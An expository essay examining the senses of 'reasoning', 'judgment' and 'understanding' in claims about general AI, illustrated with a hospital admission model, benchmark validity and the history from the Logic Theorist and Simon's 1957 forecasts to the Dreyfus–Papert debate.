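# What "Reasoning", "Judgment" and "Understanding" Mean in Claims About General AI

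## Four senses of the three words, and why the choice matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks humans can. Authors disagree about how wide that range must be, how well the machine must perform, and whether it must also be able to learn new tasks. Since the 1950s researchers have repeatedly announced that such a machine was close, and lately some have announced that it exists. Because there is no agreed direct measure of generality, they usually argue that the machine reasons, shows judgment, or understands, which are capacities people have in mind when they call one another intelligent. Whether this argument works depends on what the three words mean, and each has several meanings.

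### The words in ordinary use

Reasoning is passing from premises to conclusions. Someone who knows that a shop closes at 6:00, and sees that it is 6:30, reasons that the shop is shut. In AI, the word took on a narrower meaning early on. In a 1975 paper, *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson remarked that "reasoning" and "inference", near-synonyms in dictionaries, had come to name two different traditions in the field. Researchers in the "reasoning" tradition worked on abstract propositions and formal rules, while those in the "inference" tradition worked on concrete facts and common sense, usually by matching a situation to a stored pattern of familiar ones. Abelson suspected that people have both abilities but connect them badly. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, subjects read a short biography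 of a man who sounded like an engineer. Telling them that he came from a group of 70% lawyers and 30% engineers did not change their guesses about his job, though subjects who got only the percentages used them correctly. So by 1975, saying that a system "reasons" could refer to either ability, and even in people, having one did not guarantee the other.

Judgment is deciding well where no rule settles the matter. Immanuel Kant defined it as "the capacity to subsume under rules", which means telling whether a case falls under a given rule (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). More rules cannot replace judgment, because it takes judgment to apply them too. For example, a nurse with a protocol for chest pain still has to decide whether a patient's odd tightness under the ribs counts as chest pain.

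Of the three words, "understanding" has the widest range of uses. People understand sentences, concepts, quantum mechanics and each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, with no idea why. To understand why the coffee spilled, a person has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee jolting the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes linguistic understanding from the kinds that epistemologists mostly study. The difference matters for machines that produce text, because evidence that a program grasps what a question means is not yet evidence that it grasps why the answer is true.

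### One admission program, four verdicts

None of this settles what would make it true that a machine reasons, judges or understands. Four answers recur in the debate. A program that decides which patients to admit to hospital is a good example for showing how the answers differ, because researchers have many times built and tested the main component of such programs, a statistical model that takes facts about a patient and outputs a probability.

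In the *performance sense*, a system has a capacity if it reliably does what people need that capacity to do, regardless of how it does so. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at six hospitals. The researchers fitted a model to 1.8 million past emergency visits, then compared its predictions with those of triage nurses on whether the hospital would admit each patient in 46,912 new visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's output did not improve accuracy. If good judgment in triage means predicting who will be admitted, then it is true that the model judges well.

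That "if" matters because the model predicts whom the hospital admits, and a program that copied the doctors' decisions perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. They found that the models separate high-risk from low-risk adults well, but that this does not show that patients have better outcomes. We can't apply even the performance sense, the easiest of the four to test, until someone specifies the task.

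In the *process sense*, a system has a capacity only if it produces its results in the right way, for example by valid steps or from a correct internal model of the subject. The best-known medical case is a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) A third method was less accurate, but people could read its output, which included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern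 in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

A program that decided admissions by that rule would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the networks had picked up the same pattern, and used logistic regression instead. That model contained the asthma error too, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change its sign. The researchers could have fixed this error in the networks as well, but they worried about others that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe. In the process sense, then, "it judges well" was false of the networks, the most accurate program available. This mattered in practice because the program's predictions for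 asthmatics would have stayed accurate only as long as nobody used them to decide asthmatics' care.

People also fail this standard. Abelson's examples are of people who reach conclusions by the wrong process, and an experienced nurse may be right for reasons she cannot give. Anyone who uses a machine's faulty or obscure process to deny that it judges needs to explain why people still count as judging.

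In the *learning sense*, a system has a capacity only if it can master unfamiliar tasks from little experience. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, fitted an admission model to 2016 and 2017 records from a hospital near Perth, then ran it on the next six years of records. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.860 on the early data and an average of 0.875 later. But the average error in its forecast of the beds needed each day rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. Refitting the model every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. Each refit used all the records to date, starting from more than 130,000 visits. The task and the hospital stayed the same and the patients changed gradually, yet the model needed refitting on all those records to reduce its errors.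 That is far from mastering an unfamiliar task from a few examples, so the claim that the model "judges well" is false in the learning sense.

In the *world-involving sense*, a system has a capacity only if its words and decisions are about real things and it holds itself answerable to them. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith defended a strong version of this view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* recounts how Smith separated judgment from "reckoning", the calculation that computers excel at. For Smith, judgment includes ethical commitment and responsible action, and whoever is judging has to care about getting things right. He wrote of most computational systems that "nothing matters to them." Consider a hospital admission program that compares a number with a threshold. If a patient it turned away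 dies, the hospital, the doctors and perhaps the vendor are answerable, but the program is not. On Smith's view, it is false to say that this program "judges well", however accurate it becomes and however it gets there.

It is harder to say what would make the claim true, because no test score measures whether an outcome matters to a system. Mitchell agrees with Smith and extends the point to today's chatbots, but she presents this as her own view. Hardly anyone will dispute that outcomes don't matter to an admission program. But when a system talks about its own mistakes and apologises for them, there may be no answer that both sides would accept as a finding.

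The same four senses apply to the other two words. A program may reason in the performance sense, because its conclusions are reliably right, but not in the process sense, because the steps it prints do not support those conclusions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly sorts views of understanding into those based on behavior, those based on the organization of internal states, and those that require a connection to the world through perception or action. Nguyen concludes that disputes over whether current systems understand often arise more from different criteria than from different evidence.

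### From a test score to general intelligence

Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a system scores when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Its makers want to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Whether matching answers are evidence of reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. The term comes from psychology, which also studies traits that cannot be observed directly, such as extraversion.

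Psychologists have standard checks for validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, several tests of the same capacity should agree with one another, and their agreement should set that capacity apart from others. If four benchmarks of mathematical reasoning rank systems in four different orders, at least some of them measure something else. Makers of AI benchmarks are only beginning to take such checks seriously. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. Reasoning was among the most common targets, at 18.5%. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most defined their target, but Bean and colleagues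 classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. The admission model has real data and exact scoring, but predicting what the doctors did still has a validity problem as a test of medical judgment, and more data won't fix it.

We can now use these terms to write out the argument that appears, usually in fewer words, in many announcements of general intelligence.

1. The system does task T.
2. People need capacity C to do T.
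3. So the system has C.
4. C is a large part of general intelligence.
5. So general intelligence is near.

Applied to the admission model, the argument is that the model predicts admissions better than nurses do, and nurses need judgment to predict them, so the model has judgment. The conclusion is then that general intelligence is near, because judgment is a large part of it. Hardly anyone would accept this argument about a hospital statistics package, although each step sounds tolerable on its own.

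The step from line 2 to line 3 is the first mistake. Line 2 is about people, who all have the same kind of brain and use it for many other things, so it doesn't show that anything else that does T must do it by the same means. Line 3 is safe only in the performance sense, where it restates line 1 with a more impressive word. Line 4 uses the learning sense, perhaps with some of the world-involving sense, because judgment seems a large part of general intelligence when a person who has it on the ward can also use it in a family quarrel or a new job. The word therefore changes its meaning between lines 3 and 4, and the conclusion depends on that change. Line 5 has a separate gap, since having a large part of something is weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

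A defender can repair the argument by using the performance sense throughout. If a system does T, and also nearly everything else that people do with their minds, then it has general intelligence in that sense, which may be the only one that counts for questions about jobs or military power. This position is respectable, but it depends entirely on the breadth of what the system can do, and a single task, however hard, adds very little breadth.

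How little depends on a number that people rarely state: the chance that a system without general intelligence would have succeeded anyway. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are general, so that the prior probability is 10%, and suppose that a general system would certainly succeed at the task. If non-general systems succeed 5% of the time, 45 of the other 900 succeed as well. A system that has succeeded is then one of 145, of which 100 are general, and the probability that it is general has risen from 10% to about 69%. If non-general systems succeed 90% of the time, 810 of them join the 100, and the probability is about 11%. The success has told us next to nothing. In general, if *q* is the rate at which non-general systems succeed, the probability after a success is

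0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *q*),

which passes one half only when *q* is below one in nine.

The value of *q* depends largely on which sense of the word is meant. If "judges well" means only that the predictions come out right, *q* is high, because narrow programs can do that. If it means that the system can learn to make an unfamiliar kind of decision from a handful of cases, *q* is presumably low, and success would be strong evidence of generality. But a good score on a fixed benchmark does not establish that kind of success. Claims that would be strong evidence of generality tend to be harder to establish than claims that would be weak evidence. People also set *q* too low when they have seen only humans do a task. Those who took chess for a sign of general intelligence made this mistake, as became clear when programs that could do nothing else played it well.

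Evidence from many successes can add up. Passing ten tasks, each of which a non-general system would pass 90% of the time, raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 24%. If a non-general system would pass each task only 50% of the time, the probability rises to about 99%. These calculations assume that a non-general system's successes are independent. If one shortcut explains them all, such as having seen the answers in training, ten successes are hardly stronger evidence than one.

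### Why the disagreement lasts

If the fault is a shift between senses, there are two rival accounts of why people have not noticed it, agreed on definitions and moved on.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", such as those of art, politics and morality. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them, and more facts do not settle the disagreement, because the words praise as well as describe. Deciding what counts as art, for example, partly means deciding what deserves admiration. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that "intelligence" has several of the marks of such a concept: it is a term of appraisal, it has many components, it can be revised as new cases turn up, and the rival parties know that they are rivals. Gallie also required an exemplar that all parties accept, and Aguilera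 Briones leaves open whether there is one here. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. He did the scoring himself, without a second rater, but the pattern is what one would expect if the parties disagree about which achievements deserve the name.

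The other account, by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), is less charitable. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that researchers and companies benefit from keeping a technical and an everyday meaning in use at once. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is ordinary. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from the everyday meaning with one audience and can fall back on the technical one when challenged. The paper's example for "reasoning" is an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that makes a language model write intermediate text before its answer. The body of that paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states, without quotation marks, that the technique elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues do not accuse anyone of lying. They use "strategic" to cover effects that were foreseeable and that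 funders, journals and newspapers reward, whatever the speaker intended.

The document in the example uses both meanings, but this doesn't show that any reader drew the wrong conclusion. Abelson's remark is also evidence that publicity isn't the whole explanation. The two traditions of 1975 had divided the vocabulary between them during technical work, and he was complaining about this to colleagues at a specialist meeting. But LaCroix and colleagues can point out that the name "artificial intelligence" itself began in 1955 as a label meant to attract attention and money to a summer workshop.

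The two accounts differ on how much a more precise vocabulary would help. Nguyen suggests that debates would become more precise if the language had a separate word for each facet of intelligence. If LaCroix and colleagues are right, such a vocabulary would settle much of the dispute, because speakers could no longer fall back on the thin meaning. If Gallie's account fits, the parties would adopt the new words and go on arguing about which of them names what matters. Each account may be true of different speakers. A rough way to tell which applies is to ask people who say that a machine reasons, judges or understands which sense they mean. Some will fall back on the thin sense, which leaves them with a weaker claim about general intelligence. Others will say that judgment has never been more than reliable performance, in nurses as much as in programs, and the disagreement with them will remain.

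## Reasoning as search: the Logic Theorist, chess and the forecasts of 1957

In the 1950s, researchers who wanted to show that computers could do intellectual work often programmed them to prove mathematical theorems. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, calls deductive reasoning "an ideal target" for programs meant to reproduce the "higher" human faculties. The best known of these programs was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 and 1956 for a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Simon was already known for studying how managers make decisions, and by the end of 1957 he and Newell were citing the program as evidence that computers would soon match the whole range of human thought.

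### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The program worked on propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived hundreds of such theorems from a few axioms. The rules of logic tell a prover which steps are legal, but not which of them lead anywhere, and a program that tries legal steps at random will almost always run out of time or memory first. The Logic Theorist started from the theorem instead and worked backward, looking for something that would be enough to prove it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe four methods, which it tried in this order:

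- Substitution: find an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b", then try to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c", then try to prove "a implies b".

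Suppose the target is "p implies p", and the program's memory contains the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". Substitution fails because no stored formula is similar enough. With detachment, the program rewrites another stored theorem as "p implies (p implies p)", whose right side is the target. It would then have to prove p, which it can't do because p stands for any statement, true or false. Forward chaining succeeds. The program already has "p implies (p or p)", so it only needs "(p or p) implies p", which substitution finds in the list of axioms.

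This is heuristic search, which means trying possible steps toward a goal and using rules of thumb (heuristics) to decide which to try first. One of the program's heuristics was to compute a rough description of each formula. The program then attempted substitution only in the stored theorems whose description matched the target's, about one in ten.

Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order, adding each theorem to its memory once it had a proof. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each, though a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The order mattered because it determined which theorems the program could use in each proof. The program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, took 15 minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed with the axioms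 alone. Its makers pointed out that people stuck on a problem respond to hints in much the same way.

The program could reason in the performance sense, within a very small domain. Its makers also wanted to show that it reasoned in the process sense, and they set a demanding standard by offering it as a theory of how people solve problems. They knew the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process." They answered that nobody had specified any other mechanism that could do the job except exhaustive search, which they estimated would need hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They also argued that the program had insight, which psychologists of the time contrasted with trial and error. For example, to get "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)", r has to replace p because the first letters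 must match, so the program tried no other replacement for p. A search that uses the structure of the problem in this way is partly insight and partly trial and error, and in their view human insight is the same mixture.

The claim that there was no other mechanism soon failed. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that used no heuristics, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The program finds the first "and", "or", "not" or "implies" in a formula, removes it by a fixed rule, and repeats this until only single letters remain on the two sides of an arrow. The formula is a theorem if, in every line that results, some letter appears on both sides. For "p implies p", one step puts p on both sides.

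Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent on reading and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. Theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove in 23 minutes, took about six seconds. Wang complained that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He wrote that their method was more elaborate than the problem required and had still failed to solve it.

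The comparison is a little unfair, because propositional logic has a decision procedure, a routine that settles every question in it, and most of mathematics does not. Wang himself accepted that partial strategies might be worth studying where no such procedure exists. A faster program also doesn't refute a theory of how people think. But Wang's program did show that a machine could do this task, for which people need ingenuity, by following a routine that requires none. A proof of a *Principia* theorem was therefore weak evidence of how the prover had found it, and even weaker evidence of general intelligence.

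Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was meant to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that sort. If the operation doesn't fit the current state, making it fit becomes a new goal. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on an instructional design site, reproduces the end of one run, in which the target is "(Q or P) and R". The program drops one subgoal because it is no easier than an earlier one, applies a different rule, and gets "(P or Q) and R". Only the order of P and Q is still wrong, so it applies the rule for swapping them to finish. The method is general in that nothing in it is specific to logic, but for each new subject people had to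 supply the operations and specify which differences each one reduced.

### From logic to the manager's judgment

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory's production. Simon and Newell published the talk jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and the blog Conversable Economist reprints much of it.

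The talk began by noting that operations research could solve only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known, practical methods. A problem can be ill-structured for three reasons. Its important variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a policy on sick leave. Its goal may be vague, like the quality of a school system. Or no practical algorithm may exist for it. Most important decisions at the top of a company are ill-structured, and companies left them to the experienced manager with his "judgment and intuition".

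The Logic Theorist found proofs by heuristics, without an algorithm, and according to Simon and Newell, people also used heuristics to solve ill-structured problems. They concluded that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans". They predicted that in "a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied."

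This is the argument from the previous section, from a task to a capacity to general intelligence, and its middle step depends on the word "ill-structured". Proving a theorem in logic meets the first condition for an ill-structured problem, because a theorem is made of symbols rather than numbers. It does not meet the second, because the goal is exact and a program can check whether each step of a proof is legal. The third condition is that no practical algorithm exists, and Wang produced one the next summer. In the case of the executive with the sick-leave policy, nobody can write down in advance what would make the policy good, and deciding that is a large part of the work. Proving theorems required no judgment of that kind from the Logic Theorist. Simon did warn his audience that successful examples of heuristic programs were "still very few", but even a hundred more programs for exactly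 defined goals would not have shown that a program could exercise such judgment.

### Four predictions for 1967

The talk then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

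The chess prediction came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue's special chips together examined around 200 million positions a second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 before making a move.

When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as important and as discovery. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The theorem was new and the program found the proof, but people had posed the question, and the theorem's importance is a matter of taste. The AI proofs of famous open problems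 in 2026, 59 years after the deadline, satisfy any reading of the prediction.

The music prediction has no agreed date of success. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon reported that "a competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting. In the 1990s, David Cope's program EMI wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners took for Bach, but critics continued to disagree about their value. In psychology, Ulric Neisser's influential textbook *Cognitive Psychology* came out in 1967, just within the ten-year limit, and compared the study of the mind to working out how a computer's program runs. This comparison spread through the field. Most theories did not become programs, but the second half of the prediction is so loose that a defender could claim partial success. In 2019, Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*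 counted only the chess match as a success among the four predictions.

When the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He added that in the equivalent position he would make them again "for the same reasons". The predictions failed as ten-year forecasts, but they have held up better than most people expected in 1970 as claims about what computers would one day do. Simon's reasons have done worst, because they were about human thinking. Deep Blue used rules of thumb to evaluate positions, so it was a heuristic search program in the broad sense, but it won by examining millions of times more positions than any person could.

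Another of Simon's forecasts has a worse reputation, partly because people quote it without its context. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He then used the economic principle of comparative advantage to explain which work people would still do. For example, if a machine can do ten times as many calculations as a clerk but serve only twice as many customers, and machines are scarce, a firm gains most by using machines for the calculations and clerks for the customers. Simon therefore expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead, including those that involved dealing with other people or moving about in rough, irregular surroundings. He was wrong that machines would have the technical ability to do all human work by 1980, but he did not predict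 mass unemployment by then.

Some colleagues had doubts from the start. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, sent the journal a reply in March 1958, part of which Acquisition Talk quotes. For anyone who wished to be a prophet with honor in his own time, Bellman proposed a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He was joking about incentives, since a single program can refute a prediction of failure, while someone who predicts success can always say it is running late. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an early writer on computer chess, remarked in 1961 that judgment and insight were unusually hard for computers. This was nearly the opposite of the talk's claim, and Shannon was not generally hostile to the idea of thinking machines.

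### Dreyfus: success, then stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, made the first sustained case against the forecasts. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), a paper for RAND, described early success on easy versions of a task followed by diminishing returns in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, though pattern recognition had the least early success. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In problem solving, the Logic Theorist led to GPS, which could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. By the end of 1962 Newell was writing, with what Dreyfus called rare candor, that most of the problems of organizing such programs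 remained at least partly unsolved.

Dreyfus argued that people avoid these difficulties through three forms of information processing that programs lack. One, which he called *fringe consciousness*, is the influence of many cues that a person does not attend to one by one. In a transcript that Simon had used as evidence for heuristic search, a chess player thinking aloud begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then starts to calculate moves. Dreyfus argued that the whole position had drawn the player's attention to one part of the board, since the player plainly hadn't gone through every piece and its possible defenders.

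Another form was *essence/accident discrimination*, telling what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Dreyfus drew his evidence from GPS. To model how people plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon had the program ignore small changes to a formula, solve the simplified problem, and use that solution as a guide to the full one. But before the program ran, they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones, and Dreyfus argued that the sorting was the part that needed insight. He also found a human subject who went back and corrected an earlier step, whereas GPS carried on. Newell and Simon had noticed this too, and conceded that it implied a mechanism their program lacked.

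The remaining form, *ambiguity tolerance*, is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People rarely need to settle on an exact distance.

Dreyfus used these abilities to sort intelligent activity into four areas. The table separates decidable mathematics, where a fixed procedure can settle every question, from undecidable mathematics, where no such procedure exists.

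| Area | Examples | What a digital computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | Out of reach |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics | Only a small part |

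If this classification is right, the inference of 1957 fails, because the Logic Theorist's theorems belong to the simple formal area and the sick-leave policy to the non-formal one, so success with the theorems is no evidence that a program can handle the policy. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the Logic Theorist as a way to learn how to solve hard problems in general, and their list of such problems ranged from proving theorems to understanding English prose. Dreyfus objected that the problems on the list had little in common.

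Dreyfus argued that even a cleverer program could not sort the essential from the inessential for itself. It would need some way of telling what was essential to the sorting, and so on without end, unless a programmer stepped in. He made a similar point about betting on horses. The horse's age and record are usually enough, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every possible fact of this sort would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes lose to an intelligent person. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. His evidence included the claim that no chess program could play "even amateur chess".

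### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote an angry answer to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which he never finished. In it he reports that he arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and that the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had not predicted anything.

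Papert replied with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program is a significant development, then Dreyfus's method of finding the limits of computers has put the limit for chess in the wrong place, and nobody has reason to trust the method on translation or vision. If the program is not significant, because it only plays decent tournament chess, then the limit lies beyond what most people can do and is no obstacle to researchers who would be happy with ordinary human ability.

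Papert found the same faulty inference in Dreyfus's argument about betting on horses. Bettors can't consider every possible fact either, and they regularly lose to someone who has heard something about the jockey that they haven't. Dreyfus had shown only that a finite machine would be fallible. To conclude that machines differ from people, he also had to assume that people could take in unlimited facts. Papert called this the "superhuman human fallacy".

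Papert also objected to Dreyfus's numbers. Dreyfus had put checkers and chess in different areas, partly on the grounds that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert estimated that a checkers position allows about seven legal moves, and a chess position about 30. Looking twenty moves ahead in checkers therefore means examining 7^20 sequences, or about 80 quadrillion, which would take a computer some 2,500 years at one sequence per microsecond. Papert did the calculation with a cautious five moves and still got centuries per game at the speeds he allowed. Neither game can be searched to the end, so they differ only in degree, and the degree changes as computers get faster. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible digital computers from the small machines of a single decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times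 their capacity might do.

Dreyfus also argued that people's use of words and recognition of patterns did not follow strict rules, and took this as a sign that no program could match them. Papert imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. Observers would find approximate descriptions of its behavior, but they might never work out exactly how it decided what was a cube and which stack to put it on. If they reasoned as Dreyfus did, they would conclude that no program could simulate a computer. Failing to find the rules behind some behavior is therefore poor evidence that no program produces it. How thinking feels from the inside is also poor evidence of this, since a person looking at a clear blue sky has no sense of the separate cells in the retina.

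Papert answered the charge of stagnation by arguing that Dreyfus relied mainly on an anthology of early papers and mistook the field's maturing for decline. He compared AI to aviation. Early aviators built and flew whole airplanes, but later the important problems were solved by people who could do neither and who worked on metals or airflow. An outsider who counted only finished airplanes would have missed most of this progress, and Papert thought Dreyfus made the same mistake by counting only finished intelligent systems. He added that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Papert also listed four barriers to building a robot with some general intelligence: things no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He thought the main barriers were money and people, because a truly intelligent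 system would have to be large and contain a great deal of knowledge. If so, the failure of a few small experiments showed very little.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping silent about the weakness of his chess program and then, in 1962, publishing an article that suggested success was close. Papert pointed out that the article reported experiments in which people followed written rules to find winning combinations. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of existing chess programs "mediocre" in print, and Dreyfus quoted that assessment elsewhere in his paper.

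### What each of them got right

Papert won the argument about what failure proves, because Dreyfus could not show that a limit was near. Dreyfus's regress argument also has a gap, since people too have to tell what is essential, and they do so without an infinite series of plans. Whatever stops the regress in people, whether habit, training or the structure of the brain, might also stop it in a machine.

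Dreyfus was wrong about chess twice. His statement about amateur chess was out of date within two years. His larger claim was that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, because good play needs a sense of the whole board. Deep Blue had nothing like the awareness he described, and it beat the best player in the world by what he called counting out. Simon and Dreyfus both wrongly believed that strong chess requires something like human judgment. Simon expected a program that had such judgment to win the championship, while Dreyfus expected programs to fail because they lacked it.

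Dreyfus was right to reject the inference to general intelligence, and Papert's reply does not justify it. Greenblatt's victory showed progress in chess. Papert himself wrote that any program that does just one thing well is at best like an idiot savant, which concedes most of the case against the 1957 talk. Dreyfus also saw, earlier than most, that programmers had done much of the work credited to their programs when they decided in advance what was relevant. He was also right that everyday language and perception would be harder to program than logic. But he was wrong to blame the digital computer. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a new kind of computer, one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". The neural networks that now translate and recognize images fit that description fairly well. They run on digital computers, but mostly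 without rules that a programmer wrote by hand.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus was answering people who thought of intelligence as a continuum. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the anthology, admitted that existing programs were at the low end, but saw no reason why steady effort should not bring them to the human level. They defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon because he had got closer to it, even though he could never reach it by climbing.

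Dreyfus later used the term *first-step fallacy* for this mistake of taking an early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about machine translation. Melanie Mitchell revived the point in her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, where the first of four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3, which people had hailed as steps toward general AI. Mitchell thinks the obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense.

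Some early successes are real first steps, so calling something a fallacy does not settle whether a particular success was one. Early chess programs, for example, were a first step toward beating the world champion, though that progress did not extend beyond chess. From Greenblatt's program to Deep Blue, the basic method remained a search through possible moves with a formula for scoring positions, and it improved through faster machines and better engineering. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against one another and found that each extra move of lookahead made it stronger by roughly the same amount. After that, people could reasonably guess when a machine would beat the champion by estimating how fast computers would improve.

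Newell and colleagues, who built the Logic Theorist, reported that its proof times rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step. Theorem 2.12 took about ten seconds when the proof needed one step and 15 minutes when it needed three, so each extra step multiplied the time by about nine and a half. At that rate, a ten-step proof would have taken roughly 200 years. The two runs had different theorems in memory, so they can't support a precise estimate, but they were a reason to ask how proof time grew before forecasting anything.

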